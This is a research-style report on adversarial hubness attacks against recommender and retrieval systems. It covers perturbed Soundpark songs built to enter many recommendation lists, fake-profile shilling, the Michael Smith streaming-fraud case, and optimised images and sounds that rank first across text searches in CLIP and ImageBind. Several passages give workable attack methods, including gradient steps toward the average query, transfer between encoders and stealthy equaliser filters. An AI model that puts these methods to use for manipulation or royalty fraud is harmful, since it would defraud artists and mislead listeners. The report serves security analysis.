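The noise is probably high-pitched because MFCCs depend on the logarithm of the energy in each frequency band, so their change depends on the factor by which the noise multiplies that energy. Music usually has little energy at high frequencies, so noise that is faint compared with the whole song can still multiply it many times. Suppose one high band holds a millionth of a song's energy, and the attacker puts all the noise, 39 dB below the song's level, into that band. The energy there rises more than a hundredfold,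 which changes the MFCCs considerably.

A single SNR for a whole song is only a rough measure of how much noise people hear, because a loud chorus can cover noise that would stand out in a quiet introduction. The SNR also varied between songs, with a standard deviation of 5.5 dB, so some altered songs were clearly noisier than average.

Later listening tests give further reason for caution about SNR. In *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) asked 200 volunteers to rate how similar altered clips sounded to the originals. The correlation between SNR and the ratings was only 0.18. This is weaker evidence about faint noise, however, because the alterations included changes of pitch and speed, which SNR is poorly suited to measure.

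Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAIA*, used a Carlini–Wagner attack on a model that identifies cover versions and on a genre classifier. Listeners rated the altered music 3.4 and 3.3 out of 5. These scores may not carry over to the Soundpark songs, since the attacks had different targets and settings, but they suggest that a formal listening test would have been worthwhile.

### Results on 15,750 songs

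Prinz and colleagues used 15,750 Soundpark songs, each at least two minutes long. Before the attack, 644 were hubs, here meaning songs on more than 25 lists, and 5,631 were anti-hubs. They attacked each of the 15,106 non-hubs separately and turned 6,381 into hubs, which is 40.5% of the catalogue and 42.2% of the songs attacked. The new hubs appeared on 48.5 lists on average, compared with 5 for the catalogue as a whole.

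They then repeated the experiment with stricter definitions of a hub:

| Hub threshold | Hubs before the attack | Songs promoted | Share of catalogue | Mean SNR of promoted songs | Their mean k-occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 644 | 6,381 | 40.5% | 39.1 dB | 48.5 |
| 50 | 203 | 4,313 | 27.4% | 38.8 dB | 85.3 |
| 75 | 83 | 3,080 | 19.6% | 38.8 dB | 119.6 |
| 100 | 32 | 2,357 | 15.0% | 38.7 dB | 153.1 |
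| 125 | 14 | 2,244 | 14.2% | 38.5 dB | 183.0 |

With a higher threshold, the song must reach more lists and there are fewer hubs to aim at, only 14 in the last row. The success rate falls as a result, but the noise in the successful songs hardly gets louder.

The program stopped as soon as it found that a song had passed 25 lists, so the average of 48.5 is not an upper limit. With the threshold set to 125, it took 2,244 songs past 125 lists. An attacker with a suitable song could therefore get it into many more lists than the first row suggests.

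Most songs that failed to become hubs were still recommended more often after the attack. Prinz and colleagues report that the k-occurrence rose for 92.9% of the songs that started on 1 to 25 lists and for 91.9% of the anti-hubs. They introduce these as results for songs that missed the threshold of 25, but elsewhere describe the figure of over 90% as covering all files. If it covers all the attacked songs, the share among those that missed the threshold was about 87%. The percentages include any increase, even from no lists to one.

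### How much a promoted song gains

The 40.5% is the share of songs that could become hubs one at a time, with the rest of the catalogue unaltered. They could not all be hubs at once, because the catalogue's lists have 78,750 places and a hub needs at least 26 of them, which leaves room for at most 3,028 hubs. The 6,381 promoted songs, at 48.5 places each, would need about 309,000 places. If many uploaders used the attack, they would compete for the same places, and the experiment does not show who would win.

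The gain for a single uploader is moderate, though it is a large improvement for a song that started as an anti-hub. A song on 48.5 lists appears on 0.3% of the lists in the catalogue, so if people played all songs equally often, the recommender would show it alongside about one play in 325. For the songs that passed the threshold of 125, the figure would be about one play in 86.

Prinz and colleagues describe the attack as artificially boosting play counts, but they measured how often songs appeared on recommendation lists. The effect on plays would depend on which songs people start from and how often they click on a recommendation. The researchers also note that, on a service that pays musicians by use, a promoted song could take an unfair share of the revenue while pushing other songs out of the lists.

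Prinz and colleagues do not report testing whether the effect survives lossy compression such as MP3, which discards sounds that people can barely hear. A service that compresses uploads before analysing them might remove part of the perturbation.

### What the attacker has to know

The method is a white-box attack, so the attacker needs access to the exact algorithm and the whole catalogue. The attacker must also be able to upload songs. Prinz and colleagues acknowledge that these requirements are considerable.

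These requirements were less demanding on Soundpark than they sound, because both the algorithm and the songs were public. A patient attacker could have collected the songs and built a copy of the recommender.

Prinz and colleagues propose two ways to attack other services with less knowledge, though they tested neither. The attacker could alter a song to make it a hub on one recommender and hope that the effect transfers to another. Or the attacker could use a service for a while, note which songs it recommends most often, and make the new song more similar to those. On Soundpark, going through the recommendations for every song would have revealed all the hubs. But the attacker would still need some model of how the service represents sound to know which changes bring a song closer to them.

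Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, make two objections to Hoedt and colleagues' version of the method. They consider it unrealistic to assume that an attacker has access to natural hubs, and they point out that the method is incompatible with modern retrieval systems, which use neural encoders (networks that turn items into embeddings).

The first objection is weak where recommendation lists are public, as on Soundpark, and stronger where each user sees only a personal selection. A natural hub may also be a poor target, since a point planted at the exact centre of the data can enter far more lists. An attacker who can estimate the centre from a sample of songs or queries may therefore do better by aiming for it than by targeting a hub.

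The second objection is correct about the published method, because its objective compares Gaussians of MFCCs, but the idea carries over to neural encoders. An attacker who has the network can replace the divergence with the cosine distance between two embeddings and compute the gradient through the network. Zhang and colleagues' own attack works much like this, but uses the average of some sample queries in place of a natural hub. It made audio hubs against neural encoders, though they tested it on searches for sounds by text description, not on music recommendation.

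### Later attacks on music models

No later study appears to have altered a song's audio to make a music recommender promote it, except Hoedt and colleagues' repeat on 5,000 songs. Recommenders based on learned music embeddings therefore remain untested against this kind of attack. Researchers have attacked other music models, and some of their methods would help someone trying to promote a song.

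The MAIA attack by Liu and colleagues rewrites only the passages of a song that affect the model's prediction most, instead of adding noise to the whole song. To find these passages, the black-box version silences short chunks one at a time, picks the chunk whose removal worsens the prediction most, and divides it further. A generative network designed to fill gaps in recordings then rewrites the chosen passages, and a search procedure adjusts the network's output until the model's prediction is wrong.

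The white-box version succeeded on 92.8% of songs against the cover-song model and 93.5% against the genre classifier. The black-box version succeeded on 80.1% and 77.9%. Listeners rated the white-box results 4.0 and 3.8 out of 5, higher than they rated those of the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack.

MAIA shows that an attacker can make learned music models give wrong answers without access to their internals. Promoting a song is harder, because MAIA succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, whereas a hub has to be close to many particular songs. The black-box search also needs the model's response to many versions of the same song. An attacker can see a song's place in a recommender's lists only once the song is in the catalogue, so each trial could require another upload and, on Soundpark, another editorial review.

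Learned models can be very fragile without training to resist attacks. In the study with 200 listeners, Liu and colleagues also tested two such models against a range of alterations based on human hearing. The cover-song model's mean average precision, a ranking score from 0 to 1, fell from 0.845 to 0.021 in the worst case, and the genre classifier's accuracy fell from 82.8% to 3.5%. Training on altered examples raised these figures to 0.535 and 46.5% at best.

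A model's design can also affect how vulnerable it is to attack. Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025), in *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, attacked models that recognise emotion in music. They found that a model built around interpretable features could resist attacks better than a conventional one, and about as well as one trained on adversarial examples.

In *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations* (2026), Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues used filters instead of noise to fool audio classifiers, including models that recognise instruments. Each filter makes some frequencies louder and others quieter, and the change to each frequency stays constant throughout the recording, much as it would with a different microphone. The attacker controls only 64 or 128 numbers, one for each frequency band, yet accuracy fell sharply. Dettmer and colleagues say weak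 filters are hard to notice.

A fixed filter would suit an attack on a recommender like Soundpark's. After the logarithm, the filter adds the same amount to every frame of the song, so it shifts the mean of the song's Gaussian and leaves the covariance almost unchanged. A musician could therefore use an equaliser, a standard tool of music production, to move a song's average timbre towards that of a hub. People might hear a difference in tone but no added noise, and compression would be unlikely to undo the change. A filter alone could cover only part of the distance to the hub, because the covariances would still differ.

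## How exposed commercial music services are

Soundpark ranked songs by their sound alone. A commercial service also has records of what its listeners play, which an uploader can't change by adding noise to a file. But some methods that use these records also search for nearest neighbours and have hubs of their own, which people can manipulate with fake accounts.

### Hubs among listeners

Bell and Koren of AT&T Labs describe neighbourhood-based collaborative filtering as interpolating an unknown rating from ratings of similar items or ratings by similar users.

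In the user-based version, the system stores each user as a row of numbers, one for every song in the catalogue. It finds the *k* users with the most similar rows, often by cosine similarity, and averages their ratings of the song in question. In its simplest form the prediction for user *u* and song *i* is

$$\hat r_{ui}=\frac{\sum_{v} s(u,v)\,r_{vi}}{\sum_{v} s(u,v)}$$

Here *r*ᵥᵢ is neighbour *v*'s rating of the song, and *s*(*u*,*v*) is the similarity between the two users, which gives closer neighbours more weight. Both sums include only the members of the *k* neighbours who have rated the song. The item-based version represents each song as a column of numbers, one per user, so two songs are neighbours if the same people like them. A streaming service can use plays instead of ratings.

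A listener's ratings, with one entry per song, have thousands of dimensions or more, and hubs arise in such data much as they do in audio data. The many missing ratings are not the cause. In user-based collaborative filtering, a hub is a person whose ratings affect the predictions for a very large number of others.

Researchers first treated hubness as a quality problem. Van Parijs and Fouss (2014), in *Improving accuracy by reducing the importance of hubs in nearest-neighbor recommendations*, looked for ways to reduce the influence of hubs, as did Knees, Schnitzer and Flexer (2014) in *Improving Neighborhood-Based Collaborative Filtering by Reducing Hubness*. Hara, Suzuki and colleagues (2015) later called hubness a cause of vulnerability in recommender systems in *Reducing Hubness*.

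### Fake profiles

The vulnerability is to shilling attacks, in which an attacker creates fake user profiles with invented ratings or plays to change what the system recommends to everyone else. Each profile gives a high rating to the song the attacker wants to promote and rates some other songs, called fillers. The fillers determine which real users the profile resembles, and therefore whose neighbour lists it enters.

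Suppose a service has 10,000 users and uses 20 neighbours for each. A fake profile gives a new song its only rating, five out of five. For every user who has that profile as a neighbour, the formula has only one rating to average, so it predicts a five. Everyone else gets no prediction. A fake profile with the average k-occurrence of 20 reaches 0.2% of users, while a hub that appears in 1,000 neighbour lists reaches 10%.

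Honest ratings reduce the effect of a fake one. If four equally similar neighbours have given a song an average rating of three, a fake rating of five from another equally similar neighbour raises the prediction only to 3.4.

An attacker can try to make a fake profile a hub by giving each filler song roughly its average rating, which places the profile near the centre of the user data. The attacker can also imitate the real users who appear on the most neighbour lists. Such profiles can significantly affect recommendations even when they make up 5% or less of the user base.

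*Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2009) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that common nearest-neighbour algorithms for collaborative filtering can be highly susceptible to manipulation, while two other classes, linear and asymptotically linear algorithms, are relatively robust. Adding listening data to an audio recommender therefore doesn't necessarily remove the weakness. The attacker may need to run accounts as well as alter an audio file, or may be able to run accounts instead.

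### New songs and mixed systems

Collaborative filtering has no data on a song with no plays. This cold-start problem is the main reason to use audio in a recommender that already has plenty of listening data. The service can compute an embedding from the audio file on the day it arrives and recommend the song to people who listen to music with similar embeddings.

Companies outside music use the same kind of search. *On Nearest Neighbors and Hubs in High-Dimensional Data*, from the advertising firm Criteo's AI Lab, describes a recommender that represents a user as a vector and returns the *k* products closest to it. The paper presents hubness as a well-known but seldom discussed property of such searches.

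A simple model shows why new songs would be the most exposed. Suppose a service scores a song for a listener as

$$\text{score}=w\,a+(1-w)\,b$$

where *a* is the similarity of its audio to the listener's usual music, *b* is the similarity based on listening records, and *w* is the weight on audio. An attacker alters the file and raises *a* from 0.5 to 0.9. For an established song with *w* = 0.2, the score rises by only 0.08. A new song has no *b*, so the service has to rely on the audio (*w* = 1), and the score rises by the full 0.4.

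The advantage may not last, because once the service has shown the song to some listeners, their plays and skips supply the missing *b*, and the service should recommend the song less if people skip it. But most new songs compete for those first listeners, and a hub would reach more of them. If they like the song, its early lead could become permanent.

Evidence from online shopping suggests that using behavioural data does not by itself protect a recommender from attacks through content. Merra (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Recommender Systems*, studied recommenders that combine people's past choices with features that a neural network extracts from product photos. Invisible changes to a photo were enough to push a product to the highest positions. An attacker would want to do something similar with a song on a music service that combines listening data with audio. But Merra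 chose systems designed around images, and a music service may give audio much less weight than those systems give images.

A service's exposure therefore depends on whether it analyzes audio with a published network that an attacker can copy, how much weight it gives the audio, and how soon it relies mainly on listening data instead. Unlike on Soundpark, an outsider can't easily find out any of these.

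### What stands between a file and a listener

Musicians normally reach the large services through a distributor, a company that delivers their recordings and passes on the royalties. According to *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026), distributors and services run technical checks against fraud and "know your customer" processes, which verify who is uploading. An attacker who needs many trial uploads to learn how the recommender responds to each version of a song would have to get all of them past these checks.

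Some services also filter by how a song was made. Deezer, a French streaming company, runs a detector for fully AI-generated music and excludes the songs it finds from its algorithmic recommendations and its editors' playlists. Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that the detector found over 42 million such tracks between January 2025 and August 2026. Deezer has also announced a setting that will let users remove these songs from search results. In July 2026, PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket* reported that the company was beginning to delete fully AI-generated tracks that someone had promoted with fake plays or that nobody had played for six months.

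The detector would stop an adversarial hub only if the song was also AI-generated. It detects traces that music generators leave in the sound and doesn't check for a suspicious position among other songs, so a human band's recording with added noise should pass. It also misses some AI-generated songs. *Music streaming platforms failed to label AI-generated songs, leaked report shows* (Lee, 2026) reports that well-known AI artists such as Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue carried no label on Deezer, Spotify, Apple Music, Tidal or YouTube.

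Services can't treat AI use alone as a sign of abuse, because almost 40% of the music released in July 2026 involved AI in some way, according to a study reported in Euronews' *Alarming study reveals that almost 40 per cent of music released globally* (2026).

Listeners can still come across a song that is kept out of recommendations. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) compares Deezer's own data with a survey of 9,000 people. In Deezer's data, 57% of people have fully AI-generated music in their playlists, but 74% of streaming users in the survey think they have none. The detector may have missed some of these songs, and listeners may have found others through search or on playlists shared by friends.

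### The money in fake streams

Streaming services usually pay recording artists from a shared pool, a percentage of revenue divided in proportion to streams. Songwriters receive royalties from a similar pool. Inflating a song's share of the streams takes money from everyone else, which gives people a motive to manipulate any part of the system that produces plays.

The best-documented case is that of Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina. In the indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), the US Department of Justice alleged that from about 2017 to 2024 Smith bought email addresses in bulk, paid people to register accounts in invented names, and used software to make those accounts play his own songs continuously. He allegedly had as many as 10,000 active accounts at times.

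According to an email from October 2017, Smith had 52 cloud-computing accounts, each running 20 bot accounts, for a total of 1,040 bots. Each bot could play about 636 songs a day, for a daily total of 661,440. At half a cent per stream, that came to $3,307 a day, or about $1.2 million a year. The operation later grew. WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026) reports 80.9 million streams in a single month of 2023, about four times the earlier rate.

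Smith needed many songs for the bots to play, because too many plays of any one song would attract attention. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down", he wrote in 2019. From 2018 the head of an AI music company supplied thousands of songs a week, and Smith gave them random titles such as "Zygotic Washstands" and random artist names such as "Calm Baseball".

The checks detected signs of fraud early, but the scheme continued for years. A distributor warned Smith about one song in March 2018, and that October it said it would remove Smith's releases because several services had reported abuse. A streaming service found similar abuse in March 2019. Smith denied wrongdoing each time. Music Business Worldwide credits the Mechanical Licensing Collective, the US body that distributes certain songwriting royalties, with a key role in identifying the fraud.

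The indictment put the proceeds at more than $10 million. Smith pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud conspiracy on 19 March 2026 and received an 18-month prison sentence on 6 October, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). He also agreed to return $8 million. Cooke describes Smith's conviction as the first for streaming fraud in the United States.

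Producing the songs has since become much easier. Wendel reports that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new deliveries on peak days. These tracks account for only 1–3% of streams. Deezer judged up to 85% of those streams to be fraudulent in 2025, and it withholds royalties for streams it identifies as fake. The figures come from one company, which also sells its detector and so has a commercial interest in the problem looking serious. Still, they show that people upload tracks on a huge scale to make money from plays that no listener chose.

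### Why a fraudster would choose bots

If the goal is royalties, an adversarial hub is a poor substitute for a bot farm. In the Soundpark attack, the average promoted song would have appeared as a recommendation beside about one play in 325 if people played all songs equally often. If a song did as well on a commercial service, and listeners played it 1% of the times it appeared, it would gain one stream for every 32,500 plays on the service. The service would need about 21 billion plays a day for the song to match the 661,440 daily streams of Smith's bots in 2017.

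The comparison is rough. Commercial catalogues are far larger than Soundpark's, and a song on 48 lists out of many millions would gain almost nothing. But a song at the centre of the data might gain much more, and an attacker could promote many songs at once.

Bots cost money. The US Department of Justice alleged that Smith moved $1.3 million of the proceeds into debit cards that paid for the accounts and other parts of the scheme. Altering a song takes only some computing time, but the attacker must first know the recommender's audio network and something about the catalogue, neither of which Smith needed to know. Cooke notes that some companies sell stream manipulation as a service, so people can pay them instead of running bots themselves.

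Other frauds use an existing artist's audience and require no knowledge of the recommender. Begeek's *Spotify piégé par de faux morceaux IA sur de vraies pages d'artistes* (2026) describes how fraudsters generate a song and cover image with AI, send them to a distributor, and pose as a real band by ticking the right boxes. The song then appears on the band's own page on Spotify and several other services, and the royalties can go to the fraudster.

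Coordinated playlists and accounts come closer to a hubness attack. If many accounts play a new song alongside established hits, or put them on the same playlists, item-based collaborative filtering will start treating the song as a neighbour of those hits. These accounts work like fake profiles with well-chosen fillers. They can bring the song to real listeners, and the attacker needs to know only which songs are popular. Bots that play only their owner's songs, as Smith's did, earn royalties but mostly link those songs to one another.

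Bulk uploading may produce hubs without any attack on the audio. About 4% of the songs in the Soundpark set were natural hubs. If AI-generated songs behaved like the rest of such a catalogue, a batch of 1,000 would include about 40 hubs, with no added noise to detect. An uploader who could test songs on a copy of the recommender could generate many and submit only those most likely to become hubs. Deezer's filter prevents this for the AI-generated songs it detects.

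A musician or promoter who has one song and wants people to hear it therefore has the best reason to alter it. Bots can inflate the song's play count, but they don't bring it any fans.

### No known attack on a commercial service

There appears to be no documented case of anyone using an adversarial hub against a commercial music service. Two likely explanations are that attackers have cheaper methods and that a private recommender is difficult to copy.

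The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a successful attack would be hard to recognise. Bot farms leave traces such as fake names, shared payment sources and accounts that play music around the clock, whereas an adversarial hub gets its plays from ordinary listeners. The service would see a song that its own recommender favours, with play counts like those of the natural hubs already in its catalogue.

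Existing rules might not clearly cover adversarial hubs either. The indictment quotes a streaming service's ban on "artificially promoting Content", which seems broad enough to include them, but one of Smith's distributors defined streaming manipulation as creating plays that do not represent genuine listening by consumers. An adversarial hub's plays would be genuine, since real people would be listening to a song the service had recommended.

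## Making one image or sound match thousands of queries

The Soundpark attack moves a song closer to other songs, but many newer search systems compare items of different kinds. A person types a few words, and the system returns the pictures or sound clips whose embeddings are most similar to that of the words. Zhang and colleagues showed that in such a system one altered image can rank first for more than four-fifths of queries, whatever their subject. Their attack works without a natural hub to target or any knowledge of the other items in the collection.

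### How text, images and sound share one space

These systems have a separate encoder for each modality, or type of data, and all the encoders produce vectors of the same length. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, covers text and images. AudioCLIP adds sound, and ImageBind covers six modalities.

Developers usually train such encoders by contrastive learning. They collect matched pairs, such as photos with their captions, and process them in batches of *N* pairs. If photo *i* has the embedding *x*ᵢ and the captions in the batch have the embeddings *y*₁, …, *y*_N, the loss for that photo is

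$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp(\cos(x_i,y_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\cos(x_i,y_j)/\tau)}$$

The fraction approaches 1 and the loss approaches 0 as the photo becomes much more similar to its own caption than to the others. The temperature τ sets how large the difference in similarity must be for the loss to get close to 0. Training adds the same loss with photos and captions swapped, and adjusts both encoders to reduce the total.

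The loss depends on differences between similarities, so a photo and its caption need not end up close together. Suppose τ is 0.01, and a photo has a similarity of 0.31 to its own caption and 0.01 to every other caption. The term for the right caption is then e³⁰, or about ten trillion, times as large as any other term, so the loss is practically zero even though 0.31 is far from 1.

In most such models, images occupy one region of the space and texts another, a separation called the modality gap. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, trace it to the start of training, when randomly initialised encoders place each modality in its own tight cluster. They proved that, under certain conditions, training first flattens each cluster along the line between the two, then aligns the matching pairs in every other direction and leaves the distance between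 the clusters in place.

### Aiming at the average query

The attacker in the main experiments can add one item to the searchable collection, called the gallery, and knows the encoders. The attacker also has a sample *Q* of the queries that people send, 100 of them in most tests. The first step is to scale the embedding of each sample query to length one and take the average:

$$c=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{\theta_{\text{text}}(q)}{\|\theta_{\text{text}}(q)\|}$$

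Here θ_text is the text encoder. The attacker then takes any image *g*, such as an advertisement, and looks for the perturbation δ that turns its embedding as far as possible towards this average:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \cos\big(\theta_{\text{image}}(g+\delta),\,c\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single value in the image. Zhang and colleagues set ε to 16/255, so no colour value could change by more than 16 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. They solved the problem with 1,000 steps of projected gradient descent, which follows the gradient and clips the result, much as the Soundpark attack does.

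For sound, Zhang and colleagues set ε, the limit on the added noise, to 0.05. If ε applies to a waveform running from −1 to 1, noise at that limit throughout would be only 26 dB below the loudest level the file can hold, and listeners could easily notice it. The researchers report no signal-to-noise ratio or listening test, so their audio hubs may be much noisier than the altered Soundpark songs.

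A hundred queries are enough because averages settle quickly. In ImageBind, two random captions have an average similarity of 0.219. If the average similarity is *s*, the average of *n* sample captions has a cosine of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{s}{s+(1-s)/n}}$$

with the average of all captions. That gives 0.86 for 10 captions and 0.98 for 100, which leaves little to gain from a larger sample. In the experiments, too, success levelled off at around 100 queries.

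The altered image came first for 85.1% of queries when Zhang and colleagues aimed it at the average of the sample captions, but for only 11.8% when they aimed it at the medoid, the most central of those captions. The geometric median, another way to compute a centre, did as well as the average. As with the HotpotQA documents, the middle of the cloud is empty, so even the most central caption is a poor substitute for a computed centre.

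### Why the gap helps the attacker

Zhang and colleagues measured the following average similarities in ImageBind:

| Compared items | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| A random image and all texts | 0.014 |
| Two random texts | 0.219 |
| Two random images | 0.292 |
| An image and its own caption | 0.311 |
| The altered image and all captions | 0.392 |
| The centre of the captions and all captions | 0.454 |

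An image is barely more similar to its own caption than to an unrelated image. Search still works because a caption's similarity to most other images is close to zero. But the caption's similarity to the correct image is also low, so an inserted image can outrank the correct one without being very similar to the caption. An image with a similarity of 0.392 to captions in general is, on average, a better match for a caption than the picture that caption describes.

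The centre scores 0.454 because averaging keeps the part that all captions share because they are text, while the differences between them mostly cancel. No vector can have a higher average similarity to the captions than their centre has.

These figures also show how far the perturbation turns the embedding. An item's average similarity to the captions equals 0.454 times the cosine of its angle to the centre. An ordinary image, at 0.014, is therefore about 88 degrees from the centre, while the altered image, at 0.392, is about 30 degrees from it. The perturbation moves the embedding out of the region where images normally lie and most of the way to the text.

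The same weakness also lets one text match many images. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) describes an attack on searches that return captions for an image. It reports that adding an optimised fragment of five tokens (words or pieces of words) to a malicious text was enough for perfect retrieval on the image collection MS COCO. It suggests that the cause is again the low similarity between images and their correct captions.

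In *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP*, Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026) searched for a single text that CLIP would match to many unrelated images. The Japanese version of their paper reports that one such text scored higher on a measure of caption-image similarity than captions generated for each image individually. Adding the text to a collection sharply reduced search performance.

### Results for text queries

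The main test used 5,000 images from MS COCO, with their 25,000 captions as queries. For sound, Zhang and colleagues used 816 clips from AudioCaps, a collection of everyday sounds with descriptions. For each set-up, they made 100 hubs, each from a randomly chosen image or clip, and added them to the gallery one at a time.

| Gallery and encoder | Hub comes first | Hub in the top ten | Right item first, before and after |
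|---|---|---|---|
| Images, ImageBind | 85.1% | 99.0% | 48.4% → 10.9% |
| Images, OpenCLIP-ViT | 84.4% | 98.9% | 48.5% → 11.3% |
| Images, OpenCLIP-RN50 | 97.6% | 99.7% | 28.3% → 1.4% |
| Images, AudioCLIP | 62.0% | 87.5% | 18.8% → 8.8% |
| Sounds, ImageBind | 52.2% | 81.3% | 10.6% → 7.3% |
| Sounds, AudioCLIP | 58.0% | 85.8% | 6.2% → 2.5% |

OpenCLIP is an open implementation of CLIP, and ViT and RN50 are two designs for its image encoder.

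In a comparison using ImageBind, the adversarial hub was the top result for 21,136 of the 25,000 captions, while the strongest natural hub was the top result for 102. Each of the 5,000 images comes first for five captions on average, so the natural hub had about 20 times the average and the adversarial hub more than 4,000 times. Natural hubness is therefore a poor guide to how much an attacker can achieve.

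The hub was more likely to displace a wrong first result than a correct one, because a clip that closely fits its description is harder to outrank. In the sound search with ImageBind, the hub took first place in 52% of searches, but the number of correct first results fell by only about a third.

One hub hardly affects the rest of the results because it takes only one place in the list. With ImageBind, the share of captions whose correct image appeared in the top ten fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%. The attack is therefore better suited to promoting an item than to making the search useless. An attacker who can upload ten hubs might fill the whole first page, but Zhang and colleagues tested only one at a time.

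The results for sound are weaker evidence than those for images because the sound gallery was so small. A service with millions of clips would have many more good matches for each description. The image gallery, with 5,000 images, is also small by commercial standards. As Li and colleagues enlarged their text database, a single centre was the nearest neighbour of a smaller share of the vectors. The modality gap may weaken this effect, since every ordinary image is far from every caption, but the galleries tested were too small to tell.

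### Searching with an image instead of text

When the queries are themselves images, the hub loses much of its advantage. Zhang and colleagues tested this on photos of 200 bird species, with one photo per species in the gallery and 5,724 others as queries. The hub ranked first for 5.5% of queries with ImageBind and 4.1% with OpenCLIP-ViT. With OpenCLIP-ViT, it ranked first only 1.9 times as often as the strongest natural hub.

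The hub still appeared in the top ten for 88% and 91% of queries respectively. These figures are less alarming than they sound, because ten results are about 5% of a gallery of 200. An item can reach the top ten even if it is closer to the query than only a few well-matched photos.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the absence of a gap explains the difference. Images are already fairly similar to one another, so an intruder has to be even more similar to a query to outrank them. This explanation fits the similarity figures, but the experiment does not isolate it, because the bird test also used a gallery 25 times smaller and pictures of a single subject. A fairer comparison would search the same gallery once with text and once with images.

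If the gap helps attackers, model developers might try to close it. *TowerBridge* (2026) describes a way to do this by editing a trained model's weights, and reports less natural hubness on all 21 CLIP models tested. In text searches for images on MS COCO, the share of wrong results that were hubs fell from 28.1% to 18.7% for the median model.

But closing the gap can create hubs. Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, classified images by finding the most similar class name. They moved the image and text vectors closer together by shifting every vector along the line between the image average and the text average. A small shift often helped, but a larger one made the model assign too many images to a few classes. The shift raises the scores of some class names more than others, depending on where each lies along that line. Neither study tested adversarial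 hubs.

### Hubs for one subject

The hubs described so far are universal hubs, which appear for queries of every kind. A concept-specific hub is meant to appear only for queries about one subject. A car dealer, for instance, may want an advertisement to appear when people search for cars and go unnoticed otherwise. The method is the same, except that the attacker averages only the queries about that subject.

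Zhang and colleagues defined subjects in two ways. They chose 100 words for visible things and, for each one, averaged all the MS COCO captions that contained it. They also divided the 25,000 captions into 1,000 clusters of similar meaning. A cluster could include both "mountain hiking" and "camping", which share no words.

| Hub | First for targeted queries | Top ten for targeted queries | First for other queries | Top ten for other queries |
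|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based | 28.6% | 61.7% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Cluster-based | 100.0% | 100.0% | 8.6% | 18.4% |

The cluster-based hubs succeeded every time because captions with similar meanings lie close to their average. Captions that share a word can be about very different scenes, so their average matches each of them less closely.

A cluster contains 25 captions on average, but a typical cluster-based hub came first for 8.6% of the captions outside its cluster, or about 2,150. That is more than 80 unrelated captions for every one it targeted, so the hub would not be hard to notice. Zhang and colleagues call these side effects a modest trade-off, which understates them. The word-based hubs came first for only about 50 unrelated captions, so they are the better example of a stealthy attack, though a less successful one.

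The perfect score also calls for some caution, because the researchers appear to have tested each hub on the same captions they averaged to make it. Their tests with queries from other collections, described below, are better evidence that the method works on new queries. Concept-specific hubs matter mainly because they remain largely effective under a form of score correction that stops universal hubs from ranking first.

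### Attackers who know less

The attacker so far has known the exact encoder and has had real queries. Zhang and colleagues also removed each of these advantages separately, again with text searches on MS COCO:

| What the attacker has | Universal hub comes first | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder (ImageBind) and 100 real queries | 85.1% | 99.0% |
| The encoder and captions of videos | 35.8% | 76.8% |
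| The encoder and descriptions of sounds | 10.6% | 41.9% |
| The encoder and descriptions of birds | 4.8% | 23.0% |
| Three other encoders, one closely related to the target, and real queries | 76.2–76.9% | 98.1–98.2% |
| Three other encoders, none closely related, and real queries | 0.1–0.2% | 0.7–1.1% |
| 100,000 calls to the encoder and real queries | 0.7–5.0% | 15.2–23.4% |

To test whether a hub transfers to other encoders, the researchers made one that worked on three encoders at once and tried it on a fourth. It succeeded about 76% of the time when the fourth was ImageBind or OpenCLIP-ViT, and almost never when it was either of the other two. ImageBind keeps the core of OpenCLIP-ViT's image encoder, so when either was the target, the attacker already had a very similar encoder, which makes the 76% nearly a white-box result.

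That may still be enough in practice. Zhang and colleagues point out that a small number of public encoders dominate real systems, so an attacker can often guess the right family. Concept-specific hubs made for ImageBind also transferred to OpenCLIP. The cluster-based hubs ranked first there for all of their targeted queries, and the word-based hubs ranked first for 26.1% of theirs.

The researchers also attacked an image search application from a tutorial by Pinecone, a company that sells a vector database. The application used a proprietary variant of CLIP. They made hubs with OpenCLIP-ViT, added them to the application's 200 bird photos and searched with other bird photos. A hub came first for 7.5% of queries and appeared in the top five for 31.7%, compared with about 2.5% for a random picture in the top five. This shows that a hub can work on a model the attacker has never seen, but the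 application was a demonstration with a tiny gallery, so the result may not hold for an actual customer's system.

An attacker without a similar model might still be able to send images to the encoder and read its output. Zhang and colleagues adapted Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that improve a score, to increase an image's similarity to the average query. With as many as 100,000 calls per hub, the best result was ranking first for 5.0% of captions. Unlike transfer, this method had some success on all four encoders. But it requires the encoder's output, and a service that returns only search results provides much less information.

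When an attacker has no real queries and uses substitutes, success depends on how closely the substitutes resemble the real ones. Video captions, which describe ordinary scenes much as MS COCO captions do, gave the best result. Descriptions of birds cover too narrow a subject to locate the centre of all captions.

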